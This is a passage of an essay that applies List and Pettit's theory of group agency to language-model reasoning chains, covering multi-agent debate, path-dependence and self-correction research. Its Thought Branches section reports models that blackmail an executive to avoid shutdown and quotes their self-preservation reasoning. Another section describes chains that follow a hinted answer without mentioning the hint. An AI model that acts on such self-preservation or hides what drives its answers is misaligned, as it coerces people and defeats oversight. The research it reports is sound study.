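It would still be a stretch to call five chains and a counter a group agent. Once the routine returns its answer, nothing remains that could detect a conflict with yesterday's answer or revise it, so the arrangement is more like an opinion poll. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September, it must either agree to cut other spending or revise one of its earlier positions. A committee of chains would need a similar record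 of its own decisions and some way of acting on it.

Other systems let the chains discuss their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which several copies of a model propose answers, criticise one another over several rounds and reach a more accurate consensus. It also describes ReConcile, a round-table system that weights each model's vote by its confidence and improved reasoning on seven benchmarks. Using different underlying models was critical to its performance. We would expect this if copies of one model mostly repeat one another's mistakes.

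Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of models with human citizens' assemblies. Across 1,980 runs, groups of five discussed 12 topics from real assemblies, using 11 configurations of frontier models. Their discussions were about as good as human ones on procedural measures such as justification and respect for others. But the groups had about a third of the diversity of perspectives of human assemblies, and discussion spread their views further apart, whereas it brings people's views closer together. If this holds more generally, we can't rely on discussion to get committees of models out of the discursive dilemma.

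There is also some evidence that groups of models need to be described separately from their members. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, report that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new biases or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. Studying one model alone wouldn't be enough to predict such a group's behaviour.

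### Threads that read one another

Group Think, a method from MediaTek Research (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025), lies between one chain and a committee of separate chains. One model writes several lines of reasoning, called threads, at the same time, and the text of each thread is available to the others as it develops. If N threads have each reached k tokens, the next token in every thread depends on the user's prompt and all N × k tokens so far. A thread can even change direction mid-sentence because another is better placed to continue.

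Hsu and colleagues tested ordinary models, with no training in working this way, on listing items, on problems that divide into parts and on programming. They measured how much of the solution the threads had covered by the time each thread reached a given length. N threads covered the solution roughly N times faster than a single chain until it was nearly complete. In the programming task, a single chain stayed far from a solution, but groups of more than four threads often reached one.

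The threads collaborate, but they don't vote. After they finish, the model reads the prompt and all the threads and writes the final answer. It acts like a committee chair who listens to the discussion and then announces a decision, which could follow the majority, adopt the best argument or ignore everyone. In List and Pettit's terms, Group Think avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving one party authority over the result.

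The implementation makes the members hard to find. In the version for data centres, the software produces one token for each thread in turn, in a single sequence of computation, and stores all the results in one cache. Each thread has its own range of position numbers, which the model uses to place tokens in the text. Apart from this numbering, the cache for two 100-token threads looks much like the cache for one 200-token chain. Counting the passes or the caches therefore doesn't show whether a sequence of passes contains one line of reasoning or several.

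Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove a related result about committees of models in general. A single chain can reproduce anything such a committee does, using the same total computation up to a constant factor. The proof constructs a single agent that plays the members in turn. We therefore can't infer from a system's answer alone that the system is a committee, because a single chain could have reached the same answer.

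Several agents can solve some tasks faster than one. Suppose the task is to say whether a string of 1,024 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A single chain has to grow in proportion to the length of the string. With one agent for each digit, neighbours can combine their results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in about ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But the agents have to send more messages as their number grows. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if the amount of communication stays fixed, a single agent can solve, in a fixed number of steps, any task that the several agents can.

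In their model, each agent starts with its own part of the input and learns about the rest only from messages. A series of passes linked by the tokens they write counts as one agent over time. This is a stipulation, not an argument about agency, but it suggests a useful test for a group, which is whether its members have private information. Unlike directors, the passes in a chain have no private information to disagree about, because each can read everything before it. Group Think's threads have hardly any either, so they may resemble a group less than five chains that never communicate do.

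### Voices in one text

The strongest evidence for a committee inside a single chain comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues' ICML paper *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). They argue that reasoning models do better partly because their chains simulate a conversation among differing perspectives.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify conversational behaviour in the chains. After controlling for chain length and problem difficulty, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, to ask a question and answer it. It was also 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more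 likely to reconcile conflicting views. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger.

Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each chain contained, described their personalities and expertise, and assigned every token to one of them. In a chain about a chemical synthesis, it found five, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions and one who recalled similar reactions. In DeepSeek-V3's chain on such a problem, it found only one, a generalist.

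Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could do this reliably by removing the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a 0.86 correlation with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check doesn't measure how often Gemini would divide one person's thinking into several voices. A better test would use working notes in which one person argues with themselves.

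Kim and colleagues also changed a model's internal activations. In a small version of DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the chains contained more questions, disagreement and checking. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

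It's not obvious that conversation was responsible. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. The surprise feature may have worked mainly because it made the model stop and check, which a person working alone also does after saying "oh, wait".

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its text began to include questions to itself and disagreements with itself. By the 120th training step, the text contained two apparent characters who referred to themselves as "we". Copies first trained on written dialogues reached 38% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28% for copies first trained on monologues about the same problems.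 With another small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

These results are good evidence that writing in the form of a dialogue helps small models learn, but they don't show that a dialogue has several participants. A mathematician who works alone also writes "we", and one novelist can write a quarrel between two characters. Kim and colleagues explicitly decline to say whether the chains are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

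A single voice can span many passes. Gemini's sceptic might speak for forty tokens and the enthusiast for the next sixty, but the same weights produce both, and each pass can read what all the voices have said. If the voices were members, then, the members would be characters that the passes produce. Keeling and Street's argument about the Ruthless Queen offers a way to defend this, because we could credit a voice with beliefs if doing so helped us predict what it says next. But the Queen has a character sheet and hours of play behind her, whereas a voice that appears for two sentences gives us little to predict. An investigator could look for voices that come back later in the same chain, keep their earlier opinions and resist arguments that the other voices accept.

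Even persistent voices would need some way to reach a joint conclusion. When the small model learned Countdown, its questions and disagreements became more frequent, but reconciliation hardly increased. Kim and colleagues suggest that its approaches competed and didn't form an effective ensemble. DeepSeek-R1 reconciles its voices more often than an ordinary model does, by writing a further sentence, such as one saying that both ideas hold under different assumptions. No rule determines how much each voice counts towards that sentence. People on a committee sometimes reach agreement this way too, but a member can still disagree after the meeting, whereas a voice in a chain could do so only if later passes kept writing its objections.

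## Checking how far early tokens bind later ones

A chain answers its questions one at a time, and each answer becomes part of the input to later passes. If early answers limit later ones, the final verdict may depend on which question the chain answered first. Courts and governments face the same problem when they decide connected questions one after another.

### Voting in sequence

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2004) analyses how individuals and groups make such decisions. List's 2002 working paper of the same title sets out the model with examples. The agent starts with an initial disposition on each proposition, the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. It then considers the propositions in some order. If the propositions it has already accepted imply an answer to the next one, it adopts that answer, even against its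 initial disposition. Otherwise it follows its disposition. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule. The result is always consistent, because the agent never accepts anything that contradicts an earlier decision.

The three judges from the contract case can follow this rule if the court forms its dispositions by majority vote. Suppose they first decide whether there was a valid contract (p), then whether it was breached (q), then whether the defendant is liable (p and q). Two judges accept p and two accept q, so the court must hold the defendant liable, although two judges think she isn't. Now suppose they start with liability. The court rejects liability and then accepts p, each by two votes to one, so it must reject q, although two judges accept it.

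There are six possible orders, and the question that comes last always loses its majority:

| Question settled last | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | yes | yes | yes |
| Breach | yes | no | no |
| Contract | no | yes | no |

List calls a decision strongly path-dependent if considering propositions in two different orders can lead to opposite answers on the same proposition. He proves that this can happen if and only if the agent's initial dispositions are inconsistent, meaning that the propositions it is disposed to accept can't all be true together. Some of those propositions then imply one answer and others imply the opposite, so the agent's answer depends on which it considers first. If the propositions can all be true together, so can the answers reached in every order, and no two orders can give opposite answers. Dispositions that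 are consistent but have gaps allow only a milder form of path-dependence, in which one order yields an answer and another leaves the question open.

A single person's reasoning can be path-dependent too. List imagines someone who is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. The same person is inclined to believe that national service reduces youth crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. He concludes that national service is unjustifiable if he starts from freedom and justifiable if he starts from crime, though every step is valid either way.

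A person can avoid path-dependence by being more rational, but a group may not be able to. List extends the impossibility theorem he proved with Pettit to show that, under similar conditions, no way of combining the members' views rules out path-dependence in all cases. So if a chain's conclusion depends on the order of its steps, that is evidence of inconsistent dispositions, but not of whether they belong to a group or to one imperfect reasoner. The second explanation is simpler because the passes share their weights.

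List also warns that whoever sets the order can change the outcome without changing anyone's views. A chatbot user can do this by asking for the verdict before the reasons.

### The order of writing

The passes in a chain are also conditioned on earlier decisions, but they work with probabilities, and the chain rule of probability can cancel out the effect of order. Under this rule, the probability of p and q together is the probability of p times the probability of q given p, or equally the probability of q times the probability of p given q. *ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) uses the rule to write the probability of a whole reasoning chain as the probability of the first step, times that of the second step given the first, and so on up to the answer. The probability of each step breaks down into token probabilities in the same way.

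Take again the model that gives p and q a probability of 60% each and treats them as independent. Its joint distribution, the list of probabilities for every combination of answers, is 36% for both, 24% for p alone, 24% for q alone and 16% for neither. The probability that it writes that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it and that she is liable is:

- premises first: 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.36
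- liability first: 0.36 × 1 × 1 = 0.36

The probability that it finds a valid contract, no breach and no liability is:

- premises first: 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24
- liability first: 0.64 × 0.375 × 1 = 0.24

Once the model has written "not liable", the probability of a valid contract is 0.24 ÷ 0.64 = 0.375. If all of a model's conditional probabilities come from one joint distribution, as they do here, the order in which it writes the verdicts doesn't change the probability of any set of them.

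Starting a run with "not liable" lowers the chance of "valid contract" from 60% to 37.5%, and starting with "liable" raises it to 100%. An early token can therefore bind the rest of its run tightly even when order doesn't change the odds over thousands of runs.

A trained model need not meet the condition. Its token probabilities multiply along the sequence to give a joint distribution over texts, but the chain rule doesn't connect the probabilities of "the contract was valid, she breached it, so she is liable" and "she is liable, because the contract was valid and she breached it", because they are different texts. Developers train the model to predict text as people wrote it, and people who open with the verdict may be writing about clearer cases than people who build up to it.

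Order also matters because each pass has limited depth. If the verdict comes first, the passes before it have to work out both premises and combine them, without writing anything down, to give "liable" the right probability. If the premises come first, the pass that writes the verdict can read them. We therefore expect order to matter most on questions too hard for a single pass.

The sampling rule can create an order effect even if the model's probabilities are coherent. Users often set the temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the premises come first, the 60% probability of each becomes 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, and the chance of "liable" is about 48%. If liability comes first, the 36% probability of "liable" becomes 0.36² ÷ (0.36² + 0.64²), or about 24%, half as much.

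At temperature zero, the model always finds the defendant liable if it starts with the premises and never does if it starts with the verdict. It behaves much like the court, except that it follows the most likely answer instead of the majority.

Early tokens bind later ones less strictly than early decisions do under List's rule, which requires an agent to accept whatever its earlier decisions imply. A forward pass with "valid" and "breached" in its input may still give "not liable" some probability, and the sampler may draw it, so a chain can contradict itself. We need experiments to find out how tightly its early tokens bind.

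### Regenerating a chain from a chosen step

Researchers measure how far early tokens bind later ones by stopping a chain at some point, keeping the text so far, and having the model complete it many times. If the final answers vary when the chain is stopped just before a certain token but agree when it is stopped just after, that token determined the answer.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested this token by token with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. At each position, they also tried probable alternatives to the original token. On one question, most continuations starting before about the 34th token gave the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, but nearly all of those starting later gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The original text contained the most probable token at every step, so the change wasn't due to an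 unlucky draw. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome carried obvious meaning, such as the year in a sentence about the current date, but others were punctuation marks, spaces, or words like "that" or "who".

Bigelow and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Zhang and others on how one wrong step can lead to a wrong answer. For example, a model that writes that the current year is 2021 will then name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state. If nothing repaired such errors, a chain of 144 steps with a 99% chance of getting each step right would be free of errors only about 24% of the time.

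In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied chains from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten hard mathematics problems. At every sentence, they had the model write 100 continuations. They then compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning.

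One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes three digits, while each of the other four 6s takes four. The model started by counting four binary digits for all five, which gives 20. The accuracy of the continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model pursued this wrong answer, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits, and the model later worked out why 20 was wrong.

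Across the 20 chains, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step influenced the final answer most. Calculations had less influence, although they made up about a third of the sentences. Once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the arithmetic mostly follows. Similarly, a board's choice to commission a report on one factory may influence its final decision more than any figure in the report.

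A single sentence decides the outcome less often than these results suggest, because Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and left out sentences that came after the model had converged on an answer. On a problem that a model always solves, hardly any sentence could change the result.

They also found that certain attention heads attend mainly to a few earlier sentences, usually plans, doubts or checks. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads, which suggests that later passes depend on some earlier steps much more than others.

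A chain binds itself earliest when the prompt asks for the answer before the reasons. The passes that write the answer can't use reasons that haven't been written yet, so we should expect the answer to be about as accurate as one given without reasoning. Experiments with filler by He and colleagues suggest that answering first can greatly reduce accuracy in mathematics.

Bogdan and colleagues ran a related test by interrupting the chain after each sentence and making the model answer at once. Calculations had the largest effect by this measure, because an interrupted model can only use results already in the text. The test missed the importance of sentence 13, a plan, because the plan's benefit came from calculations the model had yet to do. Forcing an early answer will underrate other plans for the same reason.

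### Sentences that come back and sentences that don't take

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, noticed that when a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning chain, the model often writes the same idea again a few sentences later. They therefore regenerated the chain repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts needed the sentence's resilience. Their main test was a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail.

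Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more.

If an idea keeps coming back after an experimenter deletes it, the prompt, the weights and the rest of the text are enough to produce it, so the later passes weren't following it because of the original tokens. Similarly, a company with a settled strategy would reach the same decision even if the minutes of one meeting were lost. A token is strongly binding if removing it permanently changes the chain's course, so a judge should check both how much a sentence matters and how readily the model replaces it.

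Macar and colleagues also tested planted text, which an experimenter inserts into the model's output as if the model had written it. They planted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested other options. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's chains in other runs. All of them had close to no effect on the rate of blackmail. The effect was much larger when the experimenters instead regenerated the next sentence many times and kept versions that expressed the same kind of thought. In some cases, blackmail stopped completely.

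The immediate effects differed less. Planted sentences changed the model's next steps in 62% to 65% of blackmail cases, compared with 67% for regenerated ones. But the model ignored planted sentences about a quarter of the time and regenerated ones only 11% of the time. A planted sentence may therefore alter the next few lines without changing the decision, so researchers who plant text may underestimate how strongly early tokens bind later ones.

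A bias can also build up without any decisive sentence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the chain's opening sentences into a new conversation with no hint and had the model continue 100 times.

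As more of the chain was moved, the model gave the professor's answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The model had to process the moved sentences again without the hint, so the hint must have influenced it through the words themselves. The hint had affected many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains with a hint. Similarly, a former director can keep influencing a board through the reports she commissioned, even if no one remembers that she asked for them.

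### Keeping several tokens open

Sampling forces a decision at every step because the next pass receives only one new token. In *Multiplex Thinking*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to postpone these decisions. Their model draws several tokens at each step of its reasoning, averages the vectors that represent them, and feeds the average to the next pass. When one token is much more likely than the rest, most of the draws are that token, so the result is close to ordinary sampling. The average can represent both continuations when two are about equally likely.

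They trained two small models this way with reinforcement learning and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The method came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. The larger model solved 78.0% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for a copy given the same training with ordinary tokens.

A better score doesn't show that the model followed two lines of thought at once. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier method that feeds forward a weighted average of the possible next tokens. They found that the next pass behaved almost exactly as if it had received only the most probable token. When they mixed two tokens 60 to 40, traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers, but the trace of the lower-weighted token then faded. The method also did worse on average than ordinary sampling, and adding randomness to the blend improved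 its results.

The results are compatible because Tang and colleagues train their models on blended tokens, whereas Wu and colleagues studied models trained only on ordinary ones. Training might teach a network to carry two possibilities further. But the gains could also come from the randomness, since Wu and colleagues' random version, which needs no training, reached 76.5% in the same MATH-500 comparison. For now, it is safer to assume that a pass given two options soon settles on one.

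### Whether a sampled token is a commitment

A court that finds a contract was valid commits itself to that finding. It must apply it to later questions or explain why it is withdrawing the finding. A sampled token constrains what follows because it changes the probabilities in every later pass, but it is less clear whether the token commits the chain to anything.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments. On his account, such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature only malfunctions, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet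 thinks language models are like the thermometer.

He adds that sampling doesn't make a model's output its own, since "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He thinks the argument also applies to reasoning models, which may produce several candidate answers but choose among them by likelihood, frequency or an external score, without recognising reasons as reasons.

Keshet is right that drawing a token isn't choosing, but a commitment need not begin with a choice. If a board splits evenly between two factory sites and its rules call for drawing lots, no one chooses the site. The company is still committed to it, because it signs contracts, hires staff, and has to give reasons if it pulls out. The commitment comes from how the company treats the result. Similarly, if a chain has commitments, we should look for them in what later passes do with a token. The pass that produced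 the probabilities has already finished, so a commitment would have to belong to the chain or the virtual instance.

Keshet's case also rests partly on an incomplete description of training. He writes that developers use sampling only when the model runs, and that training teaches it statistical patterns in language. This is true of the first stage, but reinforcement learning uses text that the model has sampled. Tang and colleagues, for example, had their models write eight attempts at each problem and rewarded the correct ones. This training makes the model's selections more sensitive to what works than Keshet's description suggests, though it doesn't show that the model recognises reasons.

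Keshet argues against functionalists that playing the right role doesn't make a state meaningful to the system. List and Pettit's test requires neither that kind of meaning nor moral responsibility. Pettit's robot passes the test by setting bottles upright, and no one would blame it for dropping one. Someone who accepts the test can therefore grant Keshet's conclusion about responsibility and still ask whether early tokens work as commitments.

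The evidence from the blackmail experiments is mixed. The models' declarations about survival sound like commitments, but they had hardly any influence on what the models did. Plans such as "The most direct approach would be to send Kyle an email" did influence it, even though they don't sound like solemn promises. Judging by effects, the plans are better candidates for commitments than the declarations.

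Keshet's example is a model that generates the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another. List's believer in both freedom and national service is inconsistent in much the same way. We don't conclude that he has no commitments, but we would if he saw both arguments side by side and felt no need to give up either. The same test applies to a chain when a later passage conflicts with an early plan. If the passes drift away from the plan without comment, it was only a constraint. If they keep applying it, and withdraw it in writing when it fails, the chain is treating the plan as a commitment, even if a random draw put it there.

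## Testing for rational unity through self-correction

Pettit expects any agent to answer to its own earlier judgements, and withdrawing a failed plan in writing is one case of this. For a chain, this means finding and repairing conflicts with its earlier text. Experiments on self-correction measure how often that happens, although their designers weren't testing theories of agency.

### Answering to a record

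According to Pettit, groups come to have minds of their own because of their history. A group with a purpose has to judge what would serve that purpose, so it builds up a record of judgements. Sooner or later the record implies an answer to a new question. If the members ignore the record when they vote on that question, the group may contradict itself, as the three judges did by voting on every question. It then can't pursue its purpose effectively, and neither its members nor outsiders have any reason to take it seriously.

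The party that promised lower taxes and more defence spending is in this position, but the public isn't. If an opinion poll found that people wanted both, and more spending on everything else, nobody would criticise the public for being inconsistent, because each person polled may have a consistent view.

The group can't solve this problem by always revising its past judgements either. Pettit argues that a party that dropped an old commitment whenever a new vote went against it would be just as hard to take seriously. The group has to let its past judgements decide at least some new questions. A test for a chain should therefore check whether it repairs real conflicts and whether it keeps its sound judgements.

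Pettit also separates agents from persons. An agent's attitudes must fit together, but the agent need not know that they do, and it can keep them consistent unconsciously, as animals do. A person must also be answerable for the fit. Someone who says that p is true, and that p implies q, but won't accept q owes us a justification (for example, that they changed their mind about p) or an excuse (for example, that they were too tired to think straight). In Pettit's terms, a person is "rationally unifying" as well as "rationally unified". A chain can be an agent without being rationally unifying.

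Passing this test would be evidence that the chain is an agent, but it would not make the chain a group, since the result would fit a single agent at least as well. Pettit's group of employees overruled its own members. Forward passes have no lasting opinions for the chain to overrule when it corrects its arithmetic.

### One slip and five ways to continue

Suppose a model has to work out how many pens are in 24 boxes of 17. It writes: "24 × 17 is 24 × 10 plus 24 × 7. That is 240 plus 158, which makes 398. Wait, 24 × 7 is 168, not 158. So the total is 240 plus 168, which is 408."

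The error occurs at "158" and carries through to the total. The "Wait" after "398" does not correct it, but makes a correction more likely to follow. Later passes recalculate 24 × 7, and the words "not 158" retract the earlier claim. The last sentence also replaces 398, which depended on 158.

The text could have gone on differently after "398":

| What the model writes next | What has happened |
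|---|---|
| "Wait, 24 × 7 is 168, not 158. So the total is 408." | A full repair |
| "Wait, 24 × 7 is 168, not 158. So there are 398 pens." | A withdrawal that leaves its consequences in place |
| "Wait, let me check. 24 × 7 is 158. Yes, 398." | A check that changes nothing |
| "So there are 408 pens." | A silent correction |
| "So there are 398 pens." | An error that stands |

Only the full repair gives clear evidence of unity. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanations, uses a similar division. It instructs a second model to look for claims that turn out to be wrong. If the first model never notices the conflict, the claim counts as an unresolved contradiction. Explicitly recognising the error and changing direction because of it counts as backtracking. Ruling out possibilities one after another doesn't count, because the model was never committed to them.

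How far back a correction goes also matters. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a method for training models to backtrack on puzzles such as small sudokus and to name the step they are returning to. The method gives the best grade for returning to the last correct step before the first mistake, and a lower grade for returning to an earlier correct step, because that discards good work. In the example of the pens, a model that kept 240 and replaced 158 would earn the best grade, but a model that restarted the problem would not. This grading captures both halves of Pettit's requirement.

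*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) describes a model solving a problem in which a 12 kg bucket, hanging two metres above the floor, is joined by a rope over a pulley to a 4 kg bucket. The task is to find the heavier bucket's speed when it lands. The model first got a sign wrong, then explicitly corrected it and reached the right answer, 4.43 metres per second. A version of the model fine-tuned to describe the physical system before calculating reached the same answer without the error and correction, and it generally wrote fewer phrases like "wait" and "let me check". A chain with few corrections may have made few mistakes, so the number of corrections means little unless we also know how many errors the chain made.

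### How often a correction corrects

Researchers who began testing self-correction in 2023 usually asked a model to review the answer it had just given. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which surveys this work, reports that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and that trying could make their answers worse. A later survey it cites found no convincing successes except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

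Those findings mostly concern models without reasoning training. Reasoning models often backtrack without being asked, and their training data partly explains why. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in training data. In the usual datasets of example answers, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

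Much of this activity confirms an answer the model has already given. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find each candidate answer in a chain, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

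These figures make self-correction look rarer than it is, for two reasons. Many first answers were already right and needed no correction. If a model gets 70% of its first answers right, a gain of three points means that it fixed a net 10% of the wrong ones. The method also counts it as ordinary reasoning when a model catches a slip before stating any answer, such as a wrong product halfway through a calculation. Kang and colleagues therefore show only that models seldom change an answer once they have reached it.

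Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned two small models on chains cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on the longest versions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points of this came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflection. This may be partly because each chain had to state the correct answer more than six times, so the models probably saw answers confirmed far more often than corrected.

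The timing of backtracking also matters. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) studied long chains on competition mathematics, using several definitions of backtracking that varied in strictness. Under a moderately strict one, backtracking appeared in 93% to 96% of the chains that ended correctly on the 2024 problems and in almost all of those that ended wrongly. The first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in the correct chains and 3,000 in the wrong ones. Early repair was often associated with success, and late, persistent backtracking with failure. Harder problems could cause both the backtracking and the failure, but the pattern resembles Pettit's warning about a group that never stops revising its commitments.

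In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), models solving spatial puzzles could undo their recent moves. On average, a third of their actions were undos. Weaker models used this option heavily and gained 1.1 to 2.7 points from it, while two of the strongest hardly used it and lost 1.8 to 5.8 points when it was available. Being ready to reconsider is evidently a different ability from being good at the task.

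Words like "wait" are also poor evidence that a model has reconsidered anything. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) reports that "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" often introduce redundant checks, and that models reason more efficiently without these words. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model repeatedly reaffirms the correct answer, 49.

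A check that finds no errors may still be working, since an accountant who goes through accurate books will also change nothing. It is working if it would have caught an error had there been one.

Models can also revise an answer without writing anything, so a test that counts only written corrections would miss these revisions. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal steps instead of written ones, and tracked which multiple-choice answer the model favoured at each step. It counted a reversal when the model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then another for at least three, and finally gave the second. Reversals occurred on 32% of questions, and 52% of the reversals ended at the right answer. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option whose wording most resembled the question.

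### The same error in someone else's text

Experimenters can test whether a check would catch an error by planting one. Tsui plants the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, if a user asks what 1 + 1 is and claims the answer is 3, the model explains that it is 2. But if the experimenter plants "The answer is 3" in the model's own reply, the model may stop there without correcting it.

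Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The errors ranged from trivial mistakes to flawed steps in long solutions. Since the models correct an error when a user makes it, they have the knowledge needed to correct it.

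These models correct the user but leave their own claims uncorrected, which is the reverse of what Pettit expects from an agent. A political party, for example, has to answer for its own announcements but can ignore a rival's mistakes.

Reasoning models have a much smaller blind spot, and a few correct their own errors slightly more often than a user's. The Qwen3 models are useful for comparison because they can run with or without reasoning. After a planted error, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. With reasoning still off, adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the rate to 86.8%. The weights were the same throughout, so the model alone doesn't determine whether a chain corrects its mistakes, and two chains from one model can differ greatly in their rational unity.

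However, a model with a small blind spot can still leave many errors uncorrected. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains recovered from 49.1% of realistic errors when they were in the user's text and 48.9% when the same errors were in its own.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. The models therefore knew enough to catch at least that share of these errors. The rest may be errors they can't recognise wherever they appear. The 64.5% figure shows that models treat their own text differently, but it doesn't measure the share of mistakes that go uncorrected in ordinary use.

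Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted whole passages of thinking into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The passages were of four kinds: empty rambling, answers to an unrelated question, answers to a slightly altered question, and wrong solutions. When asked directly, most models could tell that the first three kinds were unhelpful. They had much more trouble recognizing wrong solutions, and were worse at judging them than at solving the problem from scratch.

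But when the same passages appeared in the models' own thinking, accuracy fell in every case. A model asked about a polynomial, for example, might continue a planted passage on photosynthesis instead of returning to the question. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to do this when the irrelevant passage was short. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with wrong solutions and with full-length passages on an altered question, though the models still did worse than without any planted text. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to correct themselves is far from a general "meta-cognitive" awareness.

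This is compatible with Tsui's good results for reasoning models. Tsui compares how well a model recovers from its own errors and from other people's, whereas Yang and colleagues compare chains with and without the planted passage. A model that is equally bad at both kinds of recovery would show no gap in Tsui's comparison.

### Errors that nobody mentions

An error can also disappear from a chain without comment. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in five models without reasoning training in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. In one case, Bernadette has a 16-minute drive and wants to reach a film premiere five minutes before Wayne. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that she must leave nine minutes before he arrives, then used the correct figure of 21 minutes in the next step without mentioning the change.

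Silent corrections like this appeared in zero to about 2% of correct answers, depending on the model and the problems. In the 2026 version of the paper, Arcuschin and colleagues treat this as a negative result. Many of the questions were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have produced memorized answers instead of using their written working.

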